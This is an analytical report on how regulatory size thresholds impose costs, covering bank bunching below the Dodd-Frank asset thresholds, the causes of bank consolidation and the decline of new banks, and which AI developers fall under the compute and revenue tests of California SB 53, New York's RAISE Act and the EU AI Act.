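A bank that stays small to avoid a rule shows how much it dislikes the rule. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used this behavior to estimate the cost of the duties that Dodd-Frank imposed at two size thresholds. At $10 billion in assets, a bank had to run yearly stress tests (simulations of its losses in a severe recession), set up a risk committee with independent directors, report to the new consumer regulator and accept a cap on the debit-card fees it charged shops. At $50 billion, it faced further stress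 tests and stricter capital and liquidity requirements, and had to prepare a yearly plan for winding itself up in a crisis.

Without such duties, the number of banks should fall smoothly as size increases, including around $10 billion. It did so before the Act, but afterwards more banks than expected had assets just below each threshold, a pattern known as bunching.

Alvero and colleagues use the crowding of banks below the threshold to estimate the cost of the rules. A bank that would naturally have $10.1 billion in assets can escape the rules by shrinking a little. One that would naturally have $15 billion would have to give up a third of its business, so it pays the cost of the rules instead. At some size in between, the profit a bank would lose by shrinking equals that cost. The more banks crowd below the threshold, the larger this break-even size must be.

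The profit lost by shrinking comes from a model in which a bank can attract more deposits only by paying a higher interest rate. If A is the natural size of the break-even bank and T is the threshold, then the cost of the rules as a share of yearly profit is:

τ = 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x), where x = ln(A/T)

Alvero and colleagues estimated A at $10.97 billion for the lower threshold, which makes x about 0.093 and τ about 0.41 percent. A bank is willing to give up almost a tenth of its assets to avoid such a small cost because, at its natural size, it earns very little on its last few loans, having raised its deposit rate to fund them. When it shrinks, it loses those loans but pays less on its remaining deposits. For small x, the formula is close to x²/2, so a bank that shrinks by 9 percent loses much less than 9 percent of its profit.

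Banks do not stay at exactly $9.99 billion, because deposits flow in and out and asset prices move. The researchers therefore allowed for random deviations in size and looked for the compliance cost that best reproduced the sizes they observed. They repeated the calculation in cases where there should be no such cost: at both thresholds before the crisis, and at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no new duties began.

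| Threshold and period | Estimated cost, % of yearly profit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, 2010–2018 | 0.41 | 0.066 |
| $50 billion, 2010–2018 (additional cost) | 0.11 | 0.046 |
| $10 billion, 2001–2007 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| $50 billion, 2001–2007 | 0.03 | 0.034 |
| $20 billion, 2010–2017 (no new duties) | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| $40 billion, 2010–2017 (no new duties) | 0.01 | 0.071 |
| $10 billion, 2018–2019, after Congress eased the rules | 0.22 | 0.095 |
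| $50 billion, 2018–2019, after Congress eased the rules | 0.003 | 0.012 |

The result at $10 billion is solid. The estimate is six times its standard error, and the comparisons at $20 billion and before the crisis are close to zero, so banks evidently did not cluster below $10 billion merely because it is a round number.

The $50 billion estimate is less reliable because there are few banks of that size. The test at $40 billion is so imprecise that it could have missed a real cost of 0.11 percent. The cost fell after 2018, as expected, but at the $10 billion threshold the fall is small enough to be due to chance.

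For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two costs add up to 0.52 percent of profit. Banks in the data earned about 1.6 percent of their assets a year, so:

$50 billion × 1.6% × 0.52% = $4.16 million a year

That would pay for 52 compliance officers at $80,000 each. A bank just over $10 billion faces only the first cost, about $650,000 by the same arithmetic, or eight officers.

### What the bunching estimate leaves out

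The method measures only the cost of duties that begin at a size threshold. Rules that apply to every bank, such as mortgage standards and checks for money laundering, are the same for a bank with $9.9 billion in assets and one with $10.1 billion, so they give neither bank a reason to shrink. Nearly all the rules for a bank with $100 million in assets are of this kind, so the 0.41 percent figure is almost no use for estimating its compliance cost.

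It provides no evidence about economies of scale either, because the model treats the cost above a threshold as a tax on profit, which makes it proportional to size by assumption. A fixed cost of $650,000 would produce much the same crowding at the $10 billion threshold, but would be trivial for a bank with $1 trillion in assets.

Within these limits, the figure covers more than compliance cost. The cap on debit-card fees, one of the duties that start at $10 billion, takes away revenue without adding work, and a bank may shrink to keep that revenue. The estimate includes these lost fees because the method picks up whatever makes banks stay below the threshold. *Regulatory Tripwires* (Zywicki 2026), a white paper against size thresholds, wrongly states that the estimate excludes them. It also gives $4.16 million as the cost of crossing the $50 billion threshold alone, but this is the combined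 cost of the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds.

The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about what shrinking costs a bank. If a bank that turns away borrowers loses them for good, shrinking costs more than the model assumes, and the rule must be more expensive than estimated to explain the same bunching. If a bank can get under the threshold by moving assets off its books for a few days, shrinking costs little and the estimate is too high. At the average growth rate of 7.7 percent a year, a bank would grow from $10 billion to the break-even size in a little over a year, so much of what looks like avoidance may be a short delay.

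### Comparison with self-reports and accounts

Alvero and colleagues also collected other estimates of what Dodd-Frank cost banks and converted them into shares of profit. These range from 0.9 percent, for JPMorgan and Citigroup, to 9.9 percent, from a *Bank Director* magazine survey of ten banks. All are higher than the team's own estimate of 0.52 percent, and the highest is 19 times as large. Alvero and colleagues consider these gaps consistent with reports that banks inflate their figures when lobbying for lighter rules.

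Some of the gap may well be exaggeration, but the comparison cannot show how much. A banker who estimates the cost of Dodd-Frank will include rules that apply to banks of every size, and the bunching method leaves those rules out. Two of the four estimates do not come from banks' reports of their spending. The 1.8 percent estimate draws on notices in the Federal Register, and the 1.1 percent estimate is the Minneapolis Fed's simulation of new hires.

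The researchers also looked for the cost in banks' accounts, comparing banks on either side of $10 billion before and after the Act. They found no significant increase in salaries, staff numbers, legal fees or data processing at the larger banks. When they compared banks just above and just below the threshold, they found a small rise in auditing costs and little else. One reason is that some costs never appear as expenses. For example, a bank that must hold more capital gives up profit without paying anyone.

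Another reason is noise. A cost of 0.41 percent of profit is about 0.007 percent of assets, less than half the standard error of 0.018 percent for administrative expenses in the before-and-after comparison. A cost this small would not have been detectable in the accounts even if every bank had paid it in full, so the accounts neither confirm it nor rule it out.

The central trend estimate by Hogan and Burns is more than 50 times as high as the bunching estimate. The banks in the bunching data together held about $14 trillion in assets on average, so a cost of 0.52 percent of profit would come to about $1.2 billion a year for all of them. Both estimates could be right if nearly all of the cost came from rules that apply at every size, but it is more likely that the larger one also includes a good deal of spending unrelated to the Act.

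### The simulated effect on the number of banks

Threshold duties could also affect banks far below the threshold. Alvero and colleagues simulated the banking market with and without the compliance costs they had estimated, letting banks enter, grow and close until the market settled. The costs could have either encouraged or discouraged entry. Banks near a threshold lend less to stay below it, which leaves more business for newcomers. But a newcomer may one day reach the threshold itself, so it expects lower future profits.

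The second effect is slightly larger. The number of banks falls by 0.18 percent, or about ten of the 5,338 commercial banks that existed in 2015. Banks with over $50 billion in assets face the strictest rules and lose the most profit, yet their share of the industry's assets grows from 87.0 to about 87.02 percent. Mid-sized banks limit their growth, and fewer small banks enter. The market value of banks drops by 0.22 percent, compared with an actual fall of about 7 percent relative to book value between 2000–2010 and 2011–2019.

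These effects are too small to matter much for the structure of the industry. They rule out only the claim that Dodd-Frank reduced the number of banks through its duties at $10 billion and $50 billion. The simulation includes no compliance costs for small banks, and a heavy fixed cost for every new bank could deter many more entrants.

### Splitting one threshold into several

In 2019, regulators replaced the single category of banks above $50 billion with four categories, each adding a smaller set of duties than the old threshold had. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026), a Cleveland Fed study, examined bank sizes from 2016 to 2023. Bunching below $50 billion declined once the threshold was gone, and banks began to bunch below two of the new ones, at $100 billion and $250 billion. This supports the method's premise that banks bunch below a threshold to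 avoid the duties above it.

Replacing one size threshold with two that each impose half the compliance cost can lead more banks to stay small, if similar numbers of banks are near each threshold. In the model of Alvero and colleagues, halving the cost at a threshold shortens the range of sizes from which banks retreat by only about 30 percent. However, each bank that stays below a half-cost threshold gives up less profit by doing so.

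Zywicki objects to thresholds of this kind altogether, arguing that banks near them slow their growth, rearrange their assets or merge to spread the new costs over a larger business. The white paper also points out that many thresholds are fixed in dollars. Banks must still report cash transactions above $10,000, a limit from 1970 that would exceed $80,000 if it had kept up with prices. An asset threshold that isn't adjusted for inflation likewise reaches banks that are smaller in real terms each year, without any decision by Congress. In Siedlarek and Wang's data, however, several banks grew past their thresholds after 2019, so the thresholds do not appear to stop growth.

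## Whether compliance costs caused bank mergers and blocked new banks

In simulations, duties that start at $10 billion or $50 billion in assets barely change the number of banks, because nearly all banks are far smaller. But the number of US commercial banks fell from 14,483 in 1984 to 4,027 in 2023, according to *An Explanation of the Changes in the Number of Commercial Banks* (Mashange, 2024). About three quarters of that fall came before the end of 2010, the year Dodd-Frank became law.

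The FDIC's *Statistics At A Glance* gives year-end counts of 6,519 commercial banks in 2010, 5,338 in 2015, 3,942 in 2024 and 3,815 in 2025. Siems's figure for 2024 is slightly lower, at 3,914. Banking Exchange quotes Emmons, of the St. Louis Fed, as calling the decline since 1984 remarkably steady in percentage terms. However, the number of banks fell by about 4.0 percent a year from 2010 to 2018, compared with about 3.0 percent a year both from 1984 to 2010 and from 2018 to 2025. Congress passed Dodd-Frank in 2010 and a relief law in 2018, so the timing seems to fit the view that compliance costs drove consolidation.

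### Mergers, failures and missing new banks

The number of banks falls when banks merge or fail and too few new ones open to replace them. The table, calculated from the FDIC's yearly figures, includes savings institutions because the FDIC does not list their failures separately.

| Years | Mergers | Failures | New banks | Change in the number of institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 1,329 | 325 | 515 | −1,175 |
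| 2011–2018 | 1,952 | 206 | 19 | −2,252 |
| 2019–2025 | 1,022 | 17 | 62 | −1,070 |

The first three columns do not quite add up to the last, since a few banks leave in other ways, such as closing voluntarily.

Mergers removed by far the most banks, but they were about as common before the financial crisis as after it. About 3.7 percent of banks disappeared through mergers each year from 2005 to 2007, and the average for 2011 to 2018 was the same. The rate was higher from 2014 to 2018, at 4.2 percent. Failures peaked in 2009 and 2010, too early for Dodd-Frank's rules to have caused them.

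New bank openings changed far more. The FDIC counted 376 in 2006 and 2007 together, but only 19 in the eight years from 2011 to 2018. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that up to 2013 banks were leaving the industry at about the same rate as before the crisis, and that the lack of new banks accounted for about two-thirds of the decline in the number of banks.

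### The loss of market share after 2010

The best-known argument that Dodd-Frank sped up consolidation is in *The State and Fate of Community Banking*, a Harvard working paper by Lux and Greene (2015). They found that the share of US banking assets held by banks with under $10 billion in assets fell by 6 percent of its starting value between mid-2006 and mid-2010, and by more than 12 percent between mid-2010 and mid-2014. Banks with $1 billion or less lost 19 percent of their share in the later period. Lux and Greene concluded that complex and poorly coordinated regulation was accelerating consolidation.

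Lux and Greene's comparison makes the years after 2010 look worse because community banks lost share unusually slowly during the crisis. They put the share at about 41 percent in 1994 and 18 percent in 2014, and working back from their percentages gives about 22 percent in 2006. Community banks therefore lost roughly 5 percent of their share each year from 1994 to 2006, 1.5 percent a year during the crisis and 3 percent a year after Dodd-Frank.

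The pattern across loan types also fits the argument poorly. Mortgage rules made up about a third of community banks' compliance costs in 2014–2016, so the new rules should have hurt their mortgage lending most. But their share of home mortgages hardly changed, from 24.9 percent in 2010 to 25.0 percent in 2014. Their share of commercial and industrial loans, which the mortgage rules do not cover, fell from 20.6 to 16.0 percent.

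Size may have mattered among community banks. Those with over $1 billion in assets raised their share of mortgages from 11.2 to 12.6 percent, while the smaller banks' share fell from 13.7 to 12.4 percent. A fixed compliance cost would produce this pattern, but ordinary growth would too, because it moves successful banks from the smaller group to the larger one.

The law professor Adam Levitin criticized the timing in Lux and Greene's argument in Credit Slips' *Size Matters* (2015). The new consumer regulator opened a year after Dodd-Frank passed. Its first important rules took effect only in January 2014, and Lux and Greene's data end that June. A reader objected that markets adjust before rules take effect, and Levitin replied that customers would not move until a bank changed its prices or service.

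That reply is more convincing about market share than about costs or mergers. A Mercatus Center survey found that the median number of compliance employees at community banks rose from one to two in the three years after Dodd-Frank. Banks were already paying to comply with the law, so an owner who expected costs to keep rising had a reason to sell early.

Levitin also points out that Dodd-Frank exempts banks with under $10 billion in assets from some of its duties. Kaufman (2017), in *Too Small to Succeed?*, adds that observers expected fewer than half of the Act's rules to affect community banks directly. Kaufman concludes that the Act may have worsened community banks' difficulties but was not their main cause.

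Lux and Greene cite Minneapolis Fed research finding that consolidation tends to rise in the five years after a major banking law. The researchers warned that a causal link is hard to confirm. Congress tends to pass such laws after banking crises, which also leave weak banks looking for buyers.

### Why bankers consider selling

Surveys of bankers seem to support the view that compliance costs caused mergers. An opinion piece in American Banker reports that 96.7 percent of banks that had considered an acquisition offer in the past year called regulatory costs at least moderately important. *More study needed about how 'regulatory burden' drives bank consolidation* (regreport.info, 2019) describes a similar result that Federal Reserve governor Michelle Bowman cited in 2019, in which nearly 75 percent of banks weighing an offer said that regulatory costs, or a lack of economies of scale, were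 important or very important.

The samples behind these percentages are small. The piece's compliance cost figures match the 2017 survey, which 611 community banks in 37 states answered (Federal Reserve and CSBS, 2017). The next survey, in CSBS's *Community Banking in the 21st Century* (2018), had 521 respondents. Only the small minority of banks with an offer to consider can explain how they weighed it. American Banker's *Community bankers say regulations no longer such big concern* reports that these banks made up 6 percent of respondents in 2024 and 12.4 percent in 2025. If the proportion in 2017 was in that range, the 96.7 percent is a share of between 37 and 76 banks.

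The wording of the questions matters too. "At least moderately important" is a low bar for a cost that banks commonly complain about. Bowman's figure combines compliance costs with scale, so it includes banks that wanted to share other expenses, such as the cost of a mobile app. American Banker's *More research needed into why banks decide to sell, regulators say* reports that nearly 70 percent of bankers cited scale and compliance costs, while half cited the lack of a successor to their bank's current leaders.

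Even CSBS, which campaigns for lighter rules, concluded from its surveys that the wish for economies of scale was a far more important reason for mergers than regulatory costs or succession.

A rough estimate from the 2014 survey data suggests that savings on compliance alone gave small banks little reason to merge. Two average banks in the $100–250 million group spent about $537,000 a year on compliance between them, while a single bank with their combined running costs spent about $484,000. Merging would therefore save about $53,000 a year, or 0.6 percent of those running costs.

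The saving is larger if a much bigger bank buys a very small one. The average bank with under $100 million in assets spent $163,800 on compliance. If a bank with several billion dollars in assets bought it, the buyer's compliance costs would rise by only about $40,000, assuming the scale elasticity of 0.69 estimated from the survey. The merger would therefore save nearly 7 percent of the small bank's running costs, which could be enough to persuade an owner who was already thinking of selling. The buyer may also save by closing duplicate branches and cancelling computing contracts, but it would make those savings even without new regulation.

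### Acquisitions around $10 billion

Some banks responded to Dodd-Frank by buying others. In *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti found that banks approaching the $10 billion threshold slowed their growth by taking in deposits more slowly. As the banks crossed it, they grew faster again, mainly through acquisitions.

Nicoletti told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that a bank that crosses the threshold takes on new fixed costs, which it can spread over more assets by buying another bank. The researchers found that banks near the threshold made more acquisitions after the announcement of Dodd-Frank and paid higher premiums for them. This finding is the best evidence that the Act caused particular mergers, because the change appeared at the size where the new duties began.

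It is also consistent with the bunching that Alvero and colleagues found. A bank can stay below $10 billion for a while and then go well past it by buying another bank. But if the duties cost a bank of that size only about $650,000 a year, as the bunching estimate implies, spreading that cost over more assets is a weak reason for an acquisition. Losing part of its debit-card fees, or wanting to avoid staying just above the threshold for long, may matter more.

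Few banks were in a position to do this. Lux and Greene counted 100 banking companies above $10 billion in 2014 and 6,094 below it, most of them far below. If 50 companies had each made two extra acquisitions because of the threshold, those 100 mergers would be about 5 percent of all bank mergers between 2011 and 2018. The acquired bank is often small, so the $10 billion duties may lead to its sale even though they never applied to it.

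### Branching laws, technology and rural decline

The United States had thousands of small banks partly because, for most of the country's history, the law barred banks from opening branches in other states, and some states also restricted branches within their borders. McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), in *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession*, count between 12,000 and 13,000 independent banks from 1960 to 1980. States began to relax their restrictions in the 1970s, and in 1994 Congress removed most remaining limits on interstate branching with the Riegle-Neal Act. By 2000 there were fewer than 7,000.

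Voluntary mergers peaked in 1997, when the Riegle-Neal Act opened interstate mergers nationwide. Mashange reports an average of 491 a year between 1984 and 1997 and 216 a year between 2004 and 2023. Much of the long decline in the number of banks therefore followed the removal of rules. The branching laws explain the period after 2010 less well, because banks had already had more than a decade to adjust. Some adjustment may take longer, though, since a family that owns a local bank may not sell until the founder retires.

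Economies of scale unrelated to compliance give banks another reason to merge. Lux and Greene cite research by Wheelock and Wilson that found economies of scale in banking as early as 2006. Levitin gives the example of credit cards, which require mass marketing, data analysis and computer security, and where about ten banks have 90 percent of the market. Small banks do better where loans are hard to standardise. Community banks' farm lending grew by 23 percent between 2010 and 2014, while the five largest banks cut theirs.

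A bank once needed an office near its customers, which gave small local banks some protection from competitors elsewhere. Online banking weakens that protection, and a large bank can spread the cost of its software over many more customers. In *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, a Kansas City Fed study, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) regard this as the main reason so few new banks open. The evidence linking technology to bank sales is weaker. In the CSBS surveys, banks that used a lot of technology were more likely to try to buy another bank, but technology use had no association with offers to sell.

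Rural towns have also lost people to the cities, which leaves fewer borrowers, depositors and potential managers. Jones and colleagues say that, as a side effect, investors who want to open in a growing city can buy a small rural bank and use its licence to open a branch there. This adds a competitor in the city but isn't counted as a new bank, so entry looks even rarer than it is.

### Three studies of new banks

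Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, tried to separate the effects of regulation from those of the weak economy. Interest rates near zero are particularly hard on new banks because they have no older loans still earning higher rates and hold more of their assets in short-term loans to other banks. These loans made up about 22 percent of assets on average at new banks, compared with under 4 percent at small established banks. Between 1984 and 2013, new banks' typical interest margin had a correlation of 0.92 with the Federal Reserve's policy rate, compared with 0.65 for small established banks and 0.27 for large ones.

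Adams and Gramlich used yearly data on about 3,100 counties from 1976 to 2013. In their model, a new bank opens in a county if it can expect to make a profit there, and the expected profit depends on population, income, interest rates and the regulations in force. One version also includes unemployment and local credit records. They represented each major law with an indicator that switches on when the law takes effect, which is 2010 for Dodd-Frank, and stays on.

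They then asked how many new banks would have opened if only the economy had changed, and how many if only the conditions represented by the 2010 indicator had changed.

| Predicted new banks per year | 2010 indicator off | 2010 indicator on |
|---|---|---|
| Economic conditions of 2006 | 136 | 9 |
| Economic conditions of 2013 | 34 | about 2 |

The last figure comes from multiplying the two reductions together. The economy alone cuts the number of new banks by 75 percent, and the 2010 indicator alone cuts it by 94 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because either change alone would have deterred many of the same founders.

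The indicator captures everything that changed around 2010 and isn't elsewhere in the model, including Dodd-Frank, fear left over from the crisis, and any extra harm from interest rates at zero. Adams and Gramlich therefore say that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none of the decline to about 93 percent of it. Even if the indicator measured only regulation, the effect of removing that regulation would depend on the economy. It would have brought back about 32 new banks a year in the conditions of 2013, a quarter of the number lost, and 127 in the conditions of 2006.

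Their paper also reports that noninterest expense at established banks did not visibly rise relative to assets after 2010, and that these banks stopped opening branches in new areas at about the same time as new banks stopped appearing. Rules aimed only at new banks cannot explain why established banks stopped opening these branches. One such rule, unrelated to Dodd-Frank, was the FDIC's 2009 extension of the period of closer supervision for new banks from three years to seven.

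McCord and colleagues simulated how the number of banks would have changed from 2007 to 2013 if new ones had opened at a more normal rate. The number fell by 269 in the simulation, compared with an actual fall of 836, so the lack of new banks explains about 68 percent of the decline. This is a share of the fall in the number of banks, whereas Adams and Gramlich's percentages refer to the fall in openings. McCord and colleagues did not estimate how much of the shortage of new banks was due to regulation.

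Adams and Gramlich did have doubts about blaming the economy for how few banks opened after 2009. Banks' interest income in that period was similar to that in the recovery from the 2001 recession and higher than in the recovery of the early 1980s, yet many more banks opened in both of those recoveries. Taken literally, their model also implies that almost no banks would open even if the economy returned to its 2006 state.

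The Federal Reserve raised its rate to between 5.25 and 5.5 percent in 2023, about the level of 2006, and the economy grew. Yet the St. Louis Fed's *Banking Analytics* (2026) counts 46 new banks from 2020 to 2025, against 892 from 2002 to 2007. Low interest rates may well have kept founders away in 2012, but they cannot explain why so few banks opened in 2023.

Jones and colleagues, with ten more years of data, looked for a longer-lasting cause. They related the number of new banks each year from 1960 to 2023 to economic growth, interest rates, technology, population changes and regulation. They measured regulation mainly by the number of pages in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, and by the average capital with which new banks opened.

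Technology, measured by private investment in computing, had the largest effect. With every factor at its average, the model predicts 182 new banks a year. An increase of one standard deviation lowers that number by 88 for computing investment, 57 for required capital, and 34 for Federal Register pages.

Relief would achieve much less in the conditions of 2023, for which the model predicts only 16 new banks. A typical cut in pages adds four banks, and a typical cut in opening capital adds seven. Because the effects multiply, Jones and colleagues put the combined gain at 13, but in their conclusion they put it at only five or six. The higher figure fits the rest of their results better.

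Capital is not strictly a compliance cost, since the bank keeps the money and can lend it, but founders have to raise it before they can open. Adams and Gramlich report a median state capital requirement of $1.5 million, compared with $3,000 in filing fees. Of the two regulatory measures, the page count is closer to compliance cost, although it covers rules for the whole economy.

The finding on technology is also less certain than it looks. Computing investment has risen almost continuously since 1960, so its estimated effect could include that of anything else that grew over the same decades, such as banking rules. The model also has only 64 yearly observations for eight explanatory factors. When Jones and colleagues added the spread of online banking to the model, computing investment no longer had a clear effect, though online banking had a negative one.

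| Study | What it explains | Main cause | Share assigned to regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Gramlich | Fall in yearly openings, 2006–2013 | Weak economy and low rates, enough for at least 75% | Anywhere from 0 to about 93% |
| McCord and colleagues | Fall in the number of banks, 2007–2013 | Lack of new banks, about 68% | No estimate |
| Jones and colleagues | Yearly openings, 1960–2023 | Technology | No percentage; relief would add 5 to 13 banks a year |

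### What happened when the rules eased

If compliance costs were driving consolidation, lighter rules should lead to fewer bank sales and more new banks. Congress eased the rules in May 2018 with a law that let banks with under $10 billion in assets use a simpler measure of capital and allowed more small banks to go 18 months between examinations instead of 12.

The FDIC counted 5 new institutions in 2017, 8 in 2018, 13 in 2019 and 7 in 2020. Openings rose until 2019 but stayed far below the 188 a year of 2006 and 2007. Mergers rose from 230 in 2017 to 259 in 2018, then fell to 226 in 2019 and 166 in 2020. The pandemic could explain most of the 2020 drop. Rising interest rates had made new banks more attractive before 2019, so the small increase in openings may not be due to the law.

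The relief was probably too small to be a good test. The CSBS surveys show no clear fall in compliance costs after 2018, and a law that hardly changed costs should not have much effect on the number of banks. The number of banks fell more slowly after 2018, but this was due much more to fewer mergers and failures than to new banks, and mergers were at their lowest in 2023 and 2024, long after the law passed.

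A second round of relief began in 2025. That November the FDIC voted to start adjusting some of its size thresholds for inflation (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), and bankers had already become less worried about regulation. Yet mergers rose from 88 in 2024 to 136 in 2025, and the share of surveyed banks that had seriously considered an offer doubled. Four new banks opened, down from six the year before.

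Easing regulation can increase mergers because regulators have to approve them. Another opinion piece in American Banker describes the approval process of the preceding years as "glacial", so owners who had wanted to sell in 2023 may only have been able to do so in 2025. The number of mergers is therefore a poor test of this round of relief. The number of new banks is a better test, but founders need time to raise capital and win approval, so changes made in late 2025 could hardly have affected how many opened that year.

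### How much of the decline to attribute to compliance costs

If the number of commercial banks had continued to fall by 3.0 percent a year after 2010, as it had since 1984, about 5,100 would have remained at the end of 2018. The actual number was 4,715. The difference of nearly 400 banks is about a fifth of the total lost over those eight years. It is a rough upper estimate of how much Dodd-Frank added to the decline, because the weak economy and near-zero interest rates also account for some of it. The Act's effect could be larger only if the decline would otherwise have slowed, for example because most of the mergers made possible by interstate branching had already happened.

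The Kansas City Fed's results suggest a smaller effect. Thirteen extra new banks a year from 2011 to 2025 would have added 195 banks, equal to 6 percent of the 3,322 institutions lost over that period. Counting only the four a year that the model links to the page count alone gives 60 banks, or 2 percent. These figures are probably too low because they apply the conditions of 2023 to all fifteen years and leave out any effect on mergers.

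Compliance costs therefore plausibly explain between a few percent and a fifth of the decline in the number of banks since 2010, mostly by keeping new banks from opening. This range covers only the costs added since 2010. Banks were already paying to comply with older rules, such as those against money laundering, and no one has estimated how many of the roughly 8,000 commercial banks lost between 1984 and 2010 would have survived without those rules.

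## Which AI developers the safety laws cover

Most banking rules apply to every bank, so even a bank with ten employees has to bear their fixed costs. The three main AI safety laws, by contrast, apply only to developers whose models take a very large amount of computing to train, and two of them reserve most of their duties for companies with high revenue. A small lab below the thresholds pays none of the fixed costs.

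### The tests and the duties

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback). A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

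New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an amended version, which Pozza, Scott and White (2026) describe as final in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same two tests as California's law.

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act presumes that general-purpose models above this threshold are capable enough to warrant extra safety duties for their developers. A Code of Practice explains how developers can meet those duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes the Act and the Code for staff at AI companies.

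| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Revenue test | Over $500 million for the stricter duties | Over $500 million for the stricter duties | None |
| Evaluation | Large developers assess catastrophic risk under their own published framework | As in California, with a more detailed framework | Developers evaluate models, with adequate access, time, computing and staff |
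| Outside testing | Large developers describe their use of third parties | As in California | Independent evaluators for each new model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Weight security | Large developers publish their practices and follow them | As in California | Protection at least against insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state |
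| Lighter treatment | At $500 million or less: a basic release report, incident reports and staff protections, with no state fines | At $500 million or less: a basic release report and incident reports, with no fines or fee | The European AI Office can grant a waiver |

Both state laws require a large developer to write and follow its own framework, which explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Neither law lists tests that a model has to pass, so the cost of evaluation depends largely on what the developer has promised. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeated one, which gives developers some reason to promise less. Both legislatures noted that the major developers already published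 such frameworks voluntarily, so the added cost for them may be small.

Lawmakers in California and New York considered compulsory outside audits and dropped them. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final text also leaves out the third-party audits that earlier drafts included. Only the European Code clearly obliges developers to bring in outside testers. It recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release.

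Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories to its safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show that it complies with the Act in another way. Kodama and Chen cite EU guidelines under which such a company is expected to explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. A small lab would probably find it cheaper to follow the Code than to demonstrate compliance on its own. Kodama and Chen gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

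New York also makes large developers pay the running costs of the new state office that oversees them. The Act divides these costs into "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If every company pays the same amount, the fee is a fixed cost and takes the highest percentage of revenue from the smallest company. If the shares are proportional to revenue, every company pays the same percentage, so the fee has no economies of scale.

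### Three developers

A leading company with $10 billion in revenue that trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and sells it in California, New York and the EU owes every duty in the table. It must also review its framework every year and send both states summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally. In New York it must file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and renew it at least every two years.

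If a thief stole this company's model weights and used them to injure someone, the company would have to report it to New York within 72 hours, the European AI Office within five days and California within 15 days. If the theft caused no harm, only the EU rules would require a report. Much of the other work overlaps, though. One framework can satisfy both states' laws if it has the detail New York requires, and both states accept a release report as part of a longer document the company publishes anyway. The second law therefore adds much less cost than the first.

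Now take a lab that has raised $2 billion from investors, has $20 million in revenue and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer in both states but not a large one. When it releases the model, it has to publish a report with seven items:

- its website
- a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the types of output, such as text or images
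- the intended uses
- any restrictions on use

That is perhaps a day's work. The lab must also report serious incidents, by the same deadlines as the leading company, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. In California it must not punish safety staff who report a danger, and an employee who sues over this and wins can recover legal fees. But neither state requires the lab to publish a framework, test the model or describe how it protects the weights. If it offers the model in the EU, it must meet the full European duties despite its low revenue.

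If a technology group with more than $500 million in revenue buys control of the lab, the lab becomes a large developer at once, because the test includes affiliates' revenue. The test doesn't include the revenue of an investor with a minority stake and no control. If the lab stays independent and its own revenue passes $500 million during 2027, the stricter duties begin in 2028.

The third developer is a small lab with $5 million in revenue that trains its models with 5 × 10^24 operations and owes none of the duties in the table. If it used 3 × 10^25 operations, it would owe the European duties but still none in California or New York.

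The wording is less clear for a small lab that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it. In both states, a model's compute includes the original training run, which seems to put the fine-tuned version over the threshold. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute. The small lab has used only a little, so on the more natural reading it isn't covered.

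### What training compute fails to measure

Compute is a proxy for a developer's ability to pay, and it also has practical advantages. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites earlier work arguing that compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, and that outsiders can verify it. A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

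But training a leading model no longer requires 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification that these counts include training after the main run. Another participant guesses that Anthropic's largest models exceeded 10^26 operations.

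One model above 10^26 operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but nearly all the duties in both states apply to individual frontier models. Even a large developer does not have to produce a release report for a model below that threshold, and its framework need not cover that model. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under either state's law, whatever its revenue. California's protection for safety staff is broader because it covers warnings about any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes.

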